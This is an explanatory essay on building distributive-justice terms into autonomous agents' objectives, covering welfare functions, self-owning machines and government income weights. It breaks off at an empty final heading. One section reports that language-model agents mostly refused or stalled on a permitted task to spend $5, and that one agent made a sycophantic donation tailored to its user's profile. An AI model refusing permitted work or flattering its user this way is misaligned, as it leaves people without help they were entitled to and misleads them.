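# Building distributive justice into an autonomous agent's objective: need, community benefit and the choice of weights

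## What a justice term in an objective is

Distributive justice is the branch of moral and political philosophy concerned with how the members of a society should share goods and burdens when there is not enough to go round. Governments, courts, employers and parents have always had to make such decisions, and software now makes some of them. A program may rank loan applicants, assign rides to drivers or pay out a relief fund. A program or machine that does this without a person approving each step is an autonomous agent. Whoever builds one has to define a good outcome in a form a computer can calculate with.

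### Objective functions and coefficients

An agent's objective is usually an objective function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the agent tries to make the score as high as possible. Anything the function leaves out does not affect the agent's choice. If a taxi dispatcher's objective is the day's total fares, the agent sends cars wherever fares are highest, and leaving a district without a taxi all evening affects the score only through the fares that district might have paid. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, observes that developers typically optimise their models for accurate prediction and efficient operation rather than for equity, so a system can meet every technical target and still fall short of what people expect of it.

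A designer who wants the neglected district to count can add a term for it:

score = fares + λ × (justice term)

Here λ is a coefficient, or weight, that sets how much the justice term counts in the objective. At λ = 0 the term drops out. The term is usually a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's outcomes into one score for the group. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, state the general problem as maximising W(U(d)), where d lists what each person receives, U converts that into how well off each person is, and W is the welfare function. A budget limits the possible values of d.

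A larger coefficient does not always produce a larger effect. Chen and Hooker trained a loan-approval model on 800 German credit records and tested it on another 200, giving the welfare term coefficients from 0.1 to 100. Changing the coefficient between 0.1 and 1 affected the results for some welfare functions, but the results at 10, 50 and 100 were close to those at 1. This was one small dataset, and the point at which the effect levels off will differ elsewhere. Still, a coefficient of 100 is by itself weak evidence of how much justice a system delivers.

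### Principles a designer might encode

Suppose an agent has $900 to share among A, B and C, whose monthly incomes are $1,400, $1,800 and $3,000. The basic-needs line, the monthly income a person needs for essentials, is $2,000. For simplicity, assume income measures how well off each person is.

An equal split gives each recipient $300, whatever their circumstances. A ends on $1,700, still short of the line, B on $2,100 and C on $3,300. The dollar gaps between them do not change, so an egalitarian may well reject the equal split. In *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) define strict egalitarianism as directing resources where they most reduce inequality in what people hold, and on that rule C gets nothing. They also set out the standard "levelling down" objection, that a strict egalitarian must choose a world where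 two people have 1 unit each over one where they have 1 and 10, although nobody is better off in the equal world.

Need is a person's shortfall from a stated minimum. A is $600 short and B is $200 short, so bringing both up to the minimum takes $800 and leaves $100. Need doesn't determine how to divide that $100. Sufficiency is the theory that everyone should have enough, as defined by such a minimum, and that inequality among people who have enough doesn't matter. Kuppler and colleagues list objections, including that the choice of minimum is somewhat arbitrary and that the theory gives no guidance above it.

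Need also doesn't fully settle how to divide a fund that is too small to bring everyone up to the line, such as $500 against the $800 of need. *Fair Distribution*, a textbook chapter by Moulin, describes three ways of rationing. Shares in proportion to need give A $375 and B $125. Equal amounts, capped at what each person needs, give A $300 and B $200. Equal losses leave each of them $150 short, so A gets $450 and B $50. Moulin finds equal losses appealing where claims reflect an objective need, as when a pharmacist runs short of insulin, and here they also leave A and B with the same income. A cruder rule that only counts how many people reach the line would lift B to it and attach no value to anything A received, because $500 cannot get A there.

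The priority view drops the line and holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, though McCarthy, in *The Priority View*, treats the exact definition as an open question. In *Equality or Priority?*, a 1991 lecture, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) discussed a case from Thomas Nagel in which a man must choose between helping two children. Parfit takes the choice to depend on two facts: one child would gain more, and the other is worse off. Nagel's answer, which Parfit (1997) repeats in a shorter version of the lecture, is that the worse-off child's claim is more urgent even though that child would gain less. Giving priority differs from aiming at equality. A dollar for A matters a lot because A lives on $1,400, and it would matter just as much if B and C did not exist. Someone who holds the priority view therefore prefers 1 and 10 to 1 and 1, and avoids levelling down.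 However, the view faces what Kuppler and colleagues call the numbers-win argument, which is that small gains to very many comfortable people can add up to more than a large gain to one person who is badly off.

Maximin blocks that addition. It selects the outcome in which the worst-off person fares best, and it comes from John Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only where they most benefit the least advantaged. With $900, it raises both A and B to $2,050. But it gives no weight to how everyone else fares. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* compares a world where 7 billion people each have $366 a year, one dollar above subsistence, with a world where one person has $365 and all the others have $80,000. Maximin selects the first world, where everyone is poor. Rawls defended the rule for the special conditions in which he imagined people choosing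 principles for their society, and did not think it suitable for choice under uncertainty in general.

Desert depends on what people did rather than on what they have. If B's work produced the $900, B has a claim to it that a table of incomes would not show. Desert also avoids an objection that Kuppler and colleagues record against equality, sufficiency and priority, that each would keep giving to a person who squanders whatever they receive. But desert seldom determines a single division. Moulin imagines a pianist who used to earn $50,000 and a violinist who used to earn $100,000, and who make $210,000 as a duo. If they divide it in proportion to their old salaries, the pianist gets $70,000 and the violinist $140,000. If each keeps the old salary and they split the surplus equally, the pianist gets $80,000 and the violinist $130,000. If neither could have produced any of it alone, $105,000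 each looks fair.

### Four forms the term can take

The simplest way to favour somebody is a fixed weight per person. With y for the dollars each person receives, the term is

W = w_A·y_A + w_B·y_B + w_C·y_C

If A's weight is 1.2 and the others are 1, moving a dollar from B to A adds 1.2 to the score and subtracts 1, a gain of 0.2. The gain is the same for every dollar, so the agent gives A all $900. A ends with $2,300, while B stays at $1,800, below the line. A weight of 1.01 or 50 would give the same result, because only the ranking of the weights matters. If all the weights are equal, every split of the money gets the same score, so the formula doesn't determine which one to choose.

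Fixed weights have a second defect, or at least a feature that a designer should choose knowingly, which is that they are attached to particular people. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, require that a fairness measure give the same score when people swap places, and fixed weights fail that test. (They call this form "priority-weighted welfare", but they mean priority for important customers, not the priority view.) The feature may be welcome for desert, which depends on who did what, but it is a mistake for need, because A's claim to extra help came from A's low income and ought to weaken as that income rises.

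A curved welfare function makes it fade. The most common one is the isoelastic function, which adds up a value for each person's final income x:

W = Σ x^(1−η) / (1−η), or Σ log x when η = 1

An extra dollar for someone with income x is worth 1/x^η, so the inequality-aversion parameter η sets how fast that value falls as income rises. Before any money changes hands, a dollar for A is worth 2.1 times a dollar for C at η = 1 and 4.6 times at η = 2. At η = 0 the function is a plain sum of incomes, and as η grows without limit it approaches maximin. Chen and Hooker write α for η. *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020), on how to choose influencers fairly, uses α for 1 − η, so a higher α there means less concern for the poor.

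The function gives the first $400 of the $900 to A, who has the lowest income and to whom each dollar is therefore worth most. That brings A level with B at $1,800. From there a dollar is worth the same to both, so they share the remaining $500 equally. In total A gets $650 and B gets $250, and both finish on $2,050. C would receive something only if the fund were large enough to lift the other two to $3,000 first. The calculation doesn't require a value of η, because any symmetric function whose curve flattens as income rises gives the same split, a result that Moulin credits to John Stuart Mill. If the curve steepens instead, so that each dollar is worth more than the last, Moulin shows that the richest person, here C, receives everything. The fixed-weight formula is a straight line, which is the boundary between these two cases.

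If a designer uses a curve and also gives A a weight of 1.2, the objective counts A's need twice, because the curve already allows for A's low income. At η = 1, the agent then gives about $836 to A and $64 to B, and A again overtakes B, ending with 1.2 times B's income.

The raw score of a curved function isn't in dollars, so it is hard to weigh against fares or revenue. Tu and colleagues convert it into the income that would give the same score if everyone had it. At η = 1, that income is about $2,327 for the $650 and $250 split and about $2,275 for the equal split. A designer can compare the difference, $52 a head, with other sums of money.

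An inequality penalty starts from the average and subtracts for spread:

W = mean income − λ × (measure of inequality)

Everything then hangs on the measure. While no money disappears, the mean stays at $2,367 however the agent divides the fund, and the penalty alone decides. With the Gini coefficient, a standard index in which 0 means perfect equality, the $650 and $250 split comes to 0.089, giving everything to A comes to 0.113 and the equal split to 0.150. So the Gini penalty agrees with the curved function. The average distance from the mean does not. It gives an identical score to every split that leaves C out and sends A at least $334, including the one that sends A all $900, because A and B both stay below the mean and a dollar moved between them changes nothing. (The generalized Gini function, which weights people by their rank from worst off to best off, gets round this without a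 separate penalty.)

The penalty can also lead an agent to level down. Take again the worlds (1, 10) and (1, 1), and measure inequality by average distance from the mean. The first world scores 5.5 − 4.5λ and the second scores 1, so if λ is above 1, an agent maximising this score would destroy the surplus if it could. Tu and colleagues require that a fairness measure never fall when somebody gains and nobody loses, and they say the penalty form meets this requirement. Judging by this example, it seems to do so only when λ is small enough.

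The last form is a guaranteed floor that comes before everything else. With z for the basic-needs line, it has two steps:

1. Make the total shortfall, Σ max(0, z − x), as small as possible.
2. Among the divisions that achieve this, choose the one with the highest score on the rest of the objective.

The agent first sends $600 to A and $200 to B, and only then uses the rest of the objective to allocate the last $100. If the rest is a curved function, A and B get $50 more each, which again gives $650 and $250. If it is the agent's own revenue, the agent keeps the $100. Philosophers call such an ordering lexical because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters tie. Rawls ranked his principles this way, with equal basic liberties ahead of anything about income. A heavy coefficient on shortfalls is a weaker guarantee, because a large enough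 gain elsewhere in the objective can outweigh any finite coefficient. Under strict precedence, however, the smallest gain below the line outweighs the biggest gain above it, which Kuppler and colleagues raise as an objection to sufficiency.

Some formulas fall between maximin and a plain sum. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that discipline, describes threshold criteria, which switch between the two when fairness would lower the total too much or when inequity gets too high. Chen and Hooker set out one that gives special priority to everyone within a distance Δ of the worst-off person, so the cutoff moves as that person's position changes. They point out that people inside that band affect the score only through the worst-off person, which is a weakness. With Δ at $500 and A still on $1,400, raising B from $1,800 to $1,900 would add nothing to the score.

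### When helping the neediest has a cost

So far the curved function, maximin, the Gini penalty and the floor with a curve behind it have all produced the same split, $650 for A and $250 for B. This is because each dollar taken from one person reached another in full. Now suppose that only half of each dollar sent to A arrives, perhaps because A lives somewhere expensive to reach.

A dollar sent to A now adds 0.5/x^η to the score, and a dollar sent to B adds 1/x^η, where x is the recipient's income. If η = 1 and B receives all $900, B has $2,700. The last dollar to B then adds 1/2,700, slightly more than the 0.5/1,400, or 1/2,800, that a first dollar to A would add. So B keeps all $900 and A, the poorest of the three, gets nothing.

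At η = 2 the same comparison favours A, and the agent moves money across until the two values are equal. That happens when B's income is √2 times A's. Write a for the amount sent to A. A ends on 1,400 + a/2 and B on 2,700 − a, so

2,700 − a = 1.414 × (1,400 + a/2)

which gives a of about $422 and leaves about $478 for B. Higher settings push further in the same direction, and more of the fund disappears on the way. C receives nothing in any of these cases.

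| η | Sent to A | Sent to B | A ends on | B ends on | Lost on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $900 | $1,400 | $2,700 | $0 |
| 2 | $422 | $478 | $1,611 | $2,278 | $211 |
| 5 | $694 | $206 | $1,747 | $2,006 | $347 |
| No limit (maximin) | $867 | $33 | $1,833 | $1,833 | $433 |

A starts to receive money at an η of about 1.06, so two designers who chose 1.0 and 1.1, thinking the numbers much the same, would disagree about whether A gets any help. Fixed weights make the change more abrupt, because A gets nothing while A's weight is below 2 and everything once it is above 2. With a floor, the agent fills B's $200 gap first, because each dollar sent to B closes the gap by a dollar. It then sends the remaining $700 to A, who ends with $1,750, still below the floor.

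This is a numerical version of Nagel's choice between the two children. Everyone who accepts the priority view agrees that A's dollar matters more, but they disagree about how much of B's gain to give up for it. η sets that amount, and somebody has to choose it. *Fair Influence Maximization* leaves the choice to the user, who can vary the parameter and inspect the solutions. That is sensible as long as the user inspects cases in which helping the worse-off person lowers the total gain. On the original $900 problem, every positive setting returns $650 and $250, so the user would learn nothing about the number they were choosing.

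## Machines and software agents that hold their own money

A company sets limits on an agent that divides its money, but a machine that kept its own earnings would have no owner to consult, so its program would determine what happened to the surplus. In 2015, the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?* described a thought experiment about such a machine by Mike Hearn, a software developer who had worked at Google and on the digital currency Bitcoin.

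### A taxi that owns itself

Hearn's driverless taxi owns itself. A passenger posts a trip on an online marketplace, taxis reply with prices, and the passenger chooses one based on price, reliability and comfort. Fares pay for fuel, insurance, repairs and the human programmers who improve the taxi's code. The taxi keeps its money in bitcoin because a bank might refuse to open an account for a car, while a bitcoin wallet doesn't have to belong to a person or organisation.

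Hearn would let the taxi make "a little bit of profit" to save for hard times. Taxis with a surplus pool it and pay a factory to build another taxi. The new taxi gives part of its profits to the taxis that paid for it until it has repaid the debt. If a city has too many taxis, some switch themselves off for a while, some drive elsewhere to find work, and some go bankrupt and are salvaged.

He thought rules like these could produce "the most moral, socially minded capitalist possible", but he did not say who should benefit. Small profits mean low fares, so passengers gain in proportion to how much they travel. If C, who had $3,000 a month in the earlier example, takes ten times as many taxis as A, who had $1,400, C saves ten times as much. Someone too poor to take taxis saves nothing. A cap on profit is a pricing rule, so a designer who cared about need would have to add another rule, such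 as a lower fare for people below the basic-needs line.

In the market Hearn describes, a taxi that gives money away has less to spend on better code and new taxis, so its design would probably spread more slowly than that of a taxi that reinvests everything. David Bailey, a car-industry expert at Aston University, doubted that self-owned taxis would survive at all, because big fleets buy and build more cheaply. Hearn himself thought Google, Uber and Lyft might well come to dominate.

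### A forest, a robot painter and a coffee machine

*terra0*, a 2016 concept paper by Seidler, Kolling and Hampshire from the Berlin University of the Arts, applies the idea to a forest. It uses a smart contract, a program on a shared digital ledger that moves money automatically when fixed conditions are met. The founders buy land and sign it over to the contract, which gives them tokens that represent its debt to them. The contract sells licences to fell trees and uses the income to buy the tokens back. Once it holds all the tokens, the forest has no outside shareholders, and the contract can save its income to buy more land.

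In the paper's example, a hectare of spruce costs about €10,000 and yields 10 cubic metres of wood a year, worth €30 each. At €300 a year, the forest takes about 33 years to earn back its cost. The example leaves out running costs and the rising value of the trees as they age.

Every six months, a separate program uses satellite pictures to estimate how much wood the contract can sell while the tree population stays constant or grows at a permitted rate. This limit resembles the guaranteed floor described earlier, but it protects trees. Seidler and colleagues mention that a forest also offers recreation, habitat for wildlife and value to a neighbouring town, but for convenience they limit the model to selling wood. This removes community benefit from the objective, apparently because timber is priced by the cubic metre and benefits such as recreation have no comparable price.

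*Gaka-chu* (Ferrer, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot arm that paints Japanese characters and sells the pictures by online auction through a smart contract. An earlier version of the paper (2022) reports that the robot sold four paintings in 2021 and repaid its lenders. The project succeeded as a test of whether a machine can run a small business, but it hardly tested values, because a business that is still paying for supplies and clearing its debts has little to share.

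BitBarista, a coffee machine from the University of Edinburgh, let its customers influence who benefited. It took payment in bitcoin and, as The MagPi's *BitBarista* reported, paid people for small jobs such as filling its water tank. According to *Bitbarista* (Pschetz, Tallyn and colleagues, 2017), each customer chose one of four priorities for the next order of beans: best quality, lowest price, lowest environmental impact or highest social responsibility. The customer paid accordingly, and a screen then showed everybody's choices so far and which beans the machine was most likely to order, though the machine only appeared to search live data on coffee-producing countries.

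In *Exploring Machine Autonomy and Provenance Data in Coffee Consumption*, Tallyn, Pschetz and colleagues (2018) placed the machine in three offices for a month. They studied how people interacted with it and with each other around it, and made recommendations for autonomous systems that a community shares. An office is a difficult setting for such a machine because colleagues share a coffee supply and may see what others can afford. In the 2017 study, one participant said she would feel embarrassed to use it at work if she had less money than the others.

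That earlier study involved 42 people, 28 at an exhibition and 14 in interviews. About 80% thought BitBarista could support a fairer production chain, but they disagreed about whose interests it served. Participants could tick more than one answer, and 71% said it was working for them, 66% for a technology company and 62% for coffee growers. At the exhibition, where the organisers stressed the machine's autonomy, 54% said it was working for itself, compared with 15% in the interviews, where the introduction was more neutral. Several interviewees could not tell where the revenue went, and only one asked where the machine got its data.

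BitBarista came closer to testing people's values than the forest or the painter did, because each purchase revealed something about what the buyer valued. Somebody who pays 20 cents more for the socially responsible beans values that label at 20 cents or more. But one interviewee said she might pick the cheapest beans because she was short of bitcoin that week, so the choices also depend on what people can afford. People who drink more coffee also choose more often, and the growers don't get to choose at all, although their incomes are at stake.

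### Language-model agents with $5 to spend

People wrote the spending rule for these machines, or at least the list of options. An agent built on a language model can choose for itself what to buy. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, a half-joking paper for the spoof computer-science conference SIGBOVIK, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave eleven such agents the details of a prepaid card holding $5 of real money. In a prompt that did not mention charity, they told the agents to spend the money on anything they liked and then report what they had bought and why.

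Seven agents refused. One accepted the task and then stalled without buying anything. The other three gave the money to charity:

| Agent | Recipient | Human help |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT 5.3 | Wikimedia Foundation | People made the payment |
| ChatGPT browser agent, memory on | Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group | People approved the final click |
| ChatGPT browser agent, memory off | Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity | None described |

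The refusals had little to do with distributive justice. MiniMax 2.5 treated the offer as credit-card fraud, and GPT 5.1 advised the researchers to freeze the card. Claude in a browser extension cited a safety rule against entering card numbers, and an agent that follows such a rule refuses before it considers who should have the money. Claude Code, which had access to the folder containing the draft paper, said it refused partly because it suspected an experiment.

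The donations are more interesting, though there are only three. With memory on, the ChatGPT agent had a profile of the account's owner, a security researcher, and chose the EFF, explaining that it suited his field. Cesarano and colleagues call this "a sycophantic inference dressed as generosity". With memory off, it chose the medical charity and referred to helping people in need. They take the second choice as a hopeful sign of the model's underlying values, but they ran each condition only once, so the difference could be chance. All the agents knew they would have to explain their purchase, which probably favoured a respectable choice. The paper counts two donations as fully autonomous in one place and only the EFF donation in another, even though the agent that made it had stopped to ask for approval.

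The experiment did not include a choice between recipients whose needs the researchers knew. Researchers who ask language models to divide a sum among people described to them come closer to testing such a choice.

### A goal to reduce global poverty

The AI Village is a public project in which agents from several companies work together on a shared goal. Its run of 20–31 October 2025 started with a charitable goal that did not mention a budget. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) takes its title from the instruction and describes the run day by day. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the account, which carries a warning that it might contain inaccuracies.

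The agents decided to build a screener, a website that tells people which government benefits they may qualify for. They collected programmes such as food assistance in the United States, Bolsa Família in Brazil and a health scheme in India, and turned the eligibility rules into a form a computer can check. They then lost days trying to put the site online because document links broke and hosting services suspended the account or blocked visitors. One agent, Claude Opus 4.1, produced a working, password-protected version that covered six countries and more than 15 programmes.

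Nobody used it. Reddit blocked the agents' attempts to advertise, so they emailed more than 50 organisations and got automatic replies, bounced messages and a polite refusal from the charity Heifer International. On the last day they tried to add two missing spaces to a configuration file but could not log in to the service that held it.

The run had no measurable effect because the agents lacked access and competence, so it did not test their values. The instruction was also ambiguous. An agent could try to lift as many people as possible over a poverty line or to shrink the total shortfall, and these aims can favour different people. The agents did not have to choose, because their screener used each government's eligibility rules to define need. A better test would give agents a budget and a working way to pay people, then compare who received the money under each reading.

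### Whether the profit is the agent's to give away

Even a competent agent with a surplus needs the right to give the money away. In the $5 experiment, the chat version of Claude declined partly on the ground that the money, even as a gift, belonged to the researchers.

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of starting from ownership. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he argued that a distribution is just if people acquired their holdings fairly and passed them on by consent, whatever pattern results. He added a third principle for correcting past injustices. In his example, a million spectators each willingly pay an extra 25 cents to see the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. Nozick argues that the new distribution is just if the earlier one was, and that keeping to a pattern such as equality or need would require constant interference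 with what people do with their money.

Taxi passengers also pay willingly, but the taxi, unlike Chamberlain, is not a person with a claim to its own labour. On Nozick's view, the earnings must therefore belong to people, most plausibly those who built the taxi and paid for it. If they chose to give up the profits and programmed the taxi to help people in need, the entitlement view would permit it, since Nozick opposed forced redistribution but not gifts. If they lent the money and expect it back, they must be repaid first, as with the robot painter's lenders. An agent that gave away a client's earnings without asking would be taking what belongs to the client. The entitlement view therefore allows a need term in the objective only if whoever owns the money consents.

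*Gaka-chu* points out that a robot cannot legally own money, though a company could hold it on the robot's behalf. Seidler and colleagues see more room for the law to change. They cite the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which has legal rights like a person's, although human guardians act for it.

Rawls offers a different reason to leave the need term out. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he applied his principles to the basic structure of society, meaning its main institutions, such as the constitution, property law and markets. The difference principle is a test for those institutions taken together. A person or firm that obeys just rules and pays its taxes may otherwise pursue its own aims, and redistribution is left to the tax system. There is also a practical case for this division of labour, because a taxi has no data on A's income or on what A has already received from other taxis.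 A thousand taxis with a need term might all help the same visible person and miss everyone else.

But the argument assumes that the taxi pays tax. A machine that holds bitcoin outside the banking system and has no legal owner might pay none, so it would use roads and courts without supporting the institutions that are supposed to handle redistribution. Rawls also thought that individuals owe each other some duties directly, including a duty to help someone in need when the burden is not excessive. On his view, private actors still have to give some help, but they don't have to work continuously to improve the position of the worst off.

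G. A. Cohen thought private actors should be held to a higher standard than this. His reply, in *Where the Action Is* (1997), begins with the inequalities that Rawls permits. If high pay persuades talented people to work harder, and the extra output helps the worst off, the difference principle allows the high pay. Cohen points out that the pay is often necessary only because talented people would choose to produce less without it. If they really accepted the principle, he argues, they would not insist on the extra money. He concludes that a just society needs fair choices by individuals as well as fair laws.

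Cohen posed a dilemma for the obvious Rawlsian reply that the principle covers only the basic structure. Rawls singled out the basic structure because it shapes people's lives profoundly. If it means only laws that the state enforces, it leaves out things like family customs, which also shape people's lives profoundly. If it includes those customs, the principle also covers the everyday choices that make them up.

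Cohen accepted that people may favour themselves to some reasonable extent. That allowance is hard to apply to a taxi, which has no family to support and would drive just as many hours on less profit. The incentive argument still applies to the people who finance the taxi, who may not do so without a return. Cohen's case is therefore strongest for money left over after costs, reserves and debts, which goes to the factory under Hearn's rules.

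Andrew Williams objected in *Incentives, Inequality, and Publicity* (1998) that duties of the kind Cohen wants are too vague for anyone to check whether others comply. This difficulty is serious for people but less serious for machines, because a coefficient in published code is much easier to check. Hearn noted that a computer can prove to an outsider which software it is running.

### Who can change the rule later

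None of this prevents an update from removing a need term. Hearn's taxi hires programmers to rewrite its code, runs the new version on half its trips, and compares the results before deciding whether to keep it. Hearn did not specify which results it compares. If it compares earnings, a version that gives nothing away will usually beat one that gives something away, so a builder who wants the need term to last has to prevent updates from changing it.

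The forest's smart contract is meant to do this with rules that nobody can change. In the simplest version, though, the founders have to adjust the programme by hand when the forest buys more land. The software that analyses the satellite pictures runs on an ordinary server, and whoever controls that server can change how much wood the contract sells. In the most advanced version, the contract creates copies of itself with different settings, each meant to be more competitive. This would put the same pressure on a need term as Hearn's trials.

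When the agent is a language model, several people can change the outcome without editing a written rule. The developer can retrain the model, and Cesarano and colleagues expect different training to remove the refusals. A user can do so by changing the prompt, or perhaps just by leaving memory switched on. In the AI Village, an organiser set the goal and partway through told the agents to split up the work instead of all fixing the same fault.

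If the rule is permanent, the numbers in it go out of date. Suppose the forest's founders wrote a basic-needs line of $2,000 a month into the contract, to apply once the forest had paid them off. After 33 years of 3% inflation, $2,000 would buy what about $750 bought at the start, and most of the people the founders meant to help would not qualify. The founders could tie the line to a published price index, but then whoever publishes the index could move the line.

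## Income weights in government cost-benefit analysis

In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that reviews federal regulations, published a coefficient that makes a dollar count for more when it goes to a poorer household. The coefficient was part of Circular A-4, OMB's guidance on comparing a regulation's benefits with its costs, and the government withdrew it fifteen months later. Unlike the builders of the taxi and the forest, OMB had to choose a number and answer objections to it in public.

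### How the formula works

An agency doing a cost-benefit analysis estimates in dollars what a regulation would gain or cost each group of people, and adds up the results. Traditionally a dollar counts the same whoever gains or loses it. In its response to public comments, OMB (2023) pointed out that this is also a choice of weights, with every weight set at 1. The 2023 circular offered an alternative:

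w = (y / y_med)^(−η), with η = 1.4

Here y is the group's median income and y_med is the national median. The formula follows from the isoelastic function because the weight is the value of an extra dollar at the group's income divided by its value at the national median. A weighted total is therefore in dollars as an American with the median income would value them.

A group on half the median income gets a weight of 2.64, and a group on twice the median gets 0.38. A dollar for the poorer group therefore counts about 7 times as much as a dollar for the richer one. With η = 1 the weights would be 2 and 0.5, a ratio of 4.

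Suppose a regulation costs the richer group $100 million and brings the poorer group benefits worth $60 million. Under the traditional method, the net loss is $40 million. With the weights, the cost falls to $38 million and the benefit rises to $158 million, for a net gain of $120 million. There would still be a net gain if the poorer group's benefits were worth only $15 million before weighting.

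OMB did not require agencies to use the weights. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, report that an agency that used them still had to publish the traditional estimate, and could choose another value of η if it suited the regulation better. The agency could not treat the weighted estimate as its main one if that estimate was less informative about people's welfare.

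The result also depends on how finely an agency divides the population. Take a town where a third of the people live on half the national median income, a third on the median and a third on twice the median. If everyone gains $100 and the agency treats the town as one group, the weight is 1. If it treats the thirds separately, the average weight is 1.34, because the poorest third's weight is further above 1 than the richest third's is below it. OMB accepted this point from a peer reviewer and recommended using the most detailed data available.

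Finding out who gains or loses can be harder than applying the formula. Another reviewer gave the example of a limit on carbon emissions, where a company may absorb the cost itself or pass it on to workers through lower wages or to customers through higher prices. Each possibility gives a different set of weights.

### Where the value of η comes from

Nobody can observe directly how much an extra dollar matters to someone, so researchers infer it from other things.

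Economists can estimate η from how people save. A person for whom extra dollars lose value quickly will want to spend about the same amount every year, and will not shift much spending into the future when interest rates rise. Economists measure the strength of that response and take its inverse as η, so a response of 0.5 gives an η of 2. This method assumes that people plan ahead and can borrow when they need to. Averaging results across studies is also a problem, because the inverse of the average response is not the average η. Responses of 0.5 and 1 average 0.75, whose inverse is 1.33, but the corresponding η values of 2 and 1 average 1.5. OMB stopped relying on one survey of saving studies after a commenter raised this problem.

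η can also be estimated from the risks people take with their own income. If a job paid either $50,000 or $100,000 with equal probability, someone with an η of 1 would accept a safe salary of as little as about $70,700 instead, and someone with an η of 1.4 would accept about $69,000. That $1,700 difference raises the ratio of the poorer group's weight to the richer group's from 4 to 7, and people's answers to such questions are rarely that precise. The method also assumes that people trade off income between different people as they do between their own possible incomes, which is reasonable only if people are broadly alike, as OMB assumed by default.

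Researchers can use surveys of life satisfaction to compare different people. They look at how reported satisfaction rises with income, but they have to assume that respondents use the scale in the same way. One of OMB's peer reviewers noted that the link between income and happiness differs between the happiest and the least happy people.

A tax schedule yields a value of η if one assumes that lawmakers designed it to cost everyone the same amount of welfare. Under that assumption,

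η = log(1 − marginal tax rate) / log(1 − average tax rate)

For someone who pays 20% of their income in tax and 30% on the last dollar, η is 1.6. If lawmakers cut the 30% rate to 25% and kept the average rate at 20%, η would fall to 1.3, even though money would be worth the same to that person. The method seems to measure what lawmakers thought was fair, or what they could pass.

For this reason OMB left out the tax evidence, along with a survey of experts whose answers might include their moral views. It started from a collection of 1,711 estimates by the economists Daniel Acland and David Greenberg, removed 75 duplicates and added three studies of how willingness to pay for a lower risk of death rises with income. That left 1,636 estimates from 158 studies, and a result of 1.37, which it rounded to 1.4. Other choices gave higher values:

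| Evidence | η | Weight at half the median | Weight at twice the median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB's selection, rounded | 1.4 | 2.64 | 0.38 | 7.0 |
| The same, without the three risk-of-death studies | 1.5 | 2.83 | 0.35 | 8.0 |
| Acland and Greenberg's main estimate | 1.6 | 3.03 | 0.33 | 9.2 |
| Acland and Greenberg, individual-level data only | 1.8 | 3.48 | 0.29 | 12.1 |

OMB described its estimate as robust, and some of the changes it tried made little difference. Using only American studies, for instance, gave 1.42. But leaving out three of the 1,636 estimates raised the result from 1.37 to 1.50. Removing three estimates could not change a simple average that much, so OMB's method must have given them much more influence than most of the others. The total of 1,636 is therefore a poor guide to how well the evidence supports OMB's figure.

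OMB treated η as a fact about how much people gain from money. If a dollar brings a poor person 7 times as much welfare as it brings a richer person, someone who only wants the largest total of welfare will give the poor person's dollar 7 times the weight. Someone who holds the priority view will give it more, because they also put extra weight on the welfare of the worse off. OMB insisted that measuring welfare is descriptive, but it also quoted a textbook's point that choosing policies by an equally weighted sum of dollars involves a value judgement when nobody compensates the losers. An agent's designer has to make a similar judgement, and cannot get it from studies of saving and risk.

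### Benefits that already favour the poor

US agencies value a small reduction in the risk of death equally for everyone, although richer people would pay more for it. OMB told agencies not to apply income weights to this value because that would weight it twice. It reasoned that willingness to pay for safety rises with income at about the same rate as the value of a dollar falls. At an exponent of 1.4, someone on half the median income would pay 0.38 times as much as someone on the median. Multiplying 0.38 by the poorer person's income weight of 2.64 gives 1, which is the uniform value.

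The two effects cancel only if the exponents match. If willingness to pay rose in proportion to income, a person on half the median income would pay half as much as a person on the median, and the weighted value would be 1.32 times the median person's. A uniform value would then give poor people's lives less weight than the formula implies. OMB acknowledged that the exponents might differ slightly in theory, but judged the difference too small to matter.

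The same problem can arise for an agent that gives out meals or rides. If it values every meal at $10, whoever eats it, that value may already favour poor people, because a poor person might be able to pay only $4. Multiplying the $10 by an income weight would then favour that person twice, while multiplying the $4 by the weight would favour them only once.

### The British version

British officials have used income weights for about two decades, following the Green Book, the Treasury's guidance on judging the costs and benefits of government proposals. According to a comment that OMB cites, the UK government used an η of 1.3 in 2023. That gives weights of 2.46 at half the median income and 0.41 at twice the median, a ratio of 6.1. British and American officials were therefore close to agreement.

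HM Treasury published a new edition of *The Green Book* in February 2026. London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* describes the new edition's analytical foundations as consistent with previous editions, so 1.3 probably still applies. The new edition defines value for money as a "balanced judgement" that includes effects on different social groups and places, as well as costs, risks and benefits that have no price. It also says the government does not choose projects only by their ratio of benefits to costs, so a proposal that scores well with income weights can still be rejected.

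The Treasury has used a different η for comparing people who live at different times. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting*, which covers how much less to count future benefits, sets η at 1.0. It cites published estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 but keeps 1.0. So a pound for someone twice as rich as the median counts for 0.41 if they are alive today, but a pound for someone who will be twice as rich because the economy has grown counts for 0.5, before any other discounting. If η measures how much money matters to people, there is no obvious reason for it to depend on when they live.

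British officials also have to work out who finally receives a benefit. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) reviews a method for applying the weights to transport projects and considers benefits that pass into other markets. For example, if a new bus line lets landlords in a poor district raise rents, part of the benefit moves from tenants, whose gains have a high weight, to landlords, whose gains probably have a low one.

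### The withdrawal of the US weights

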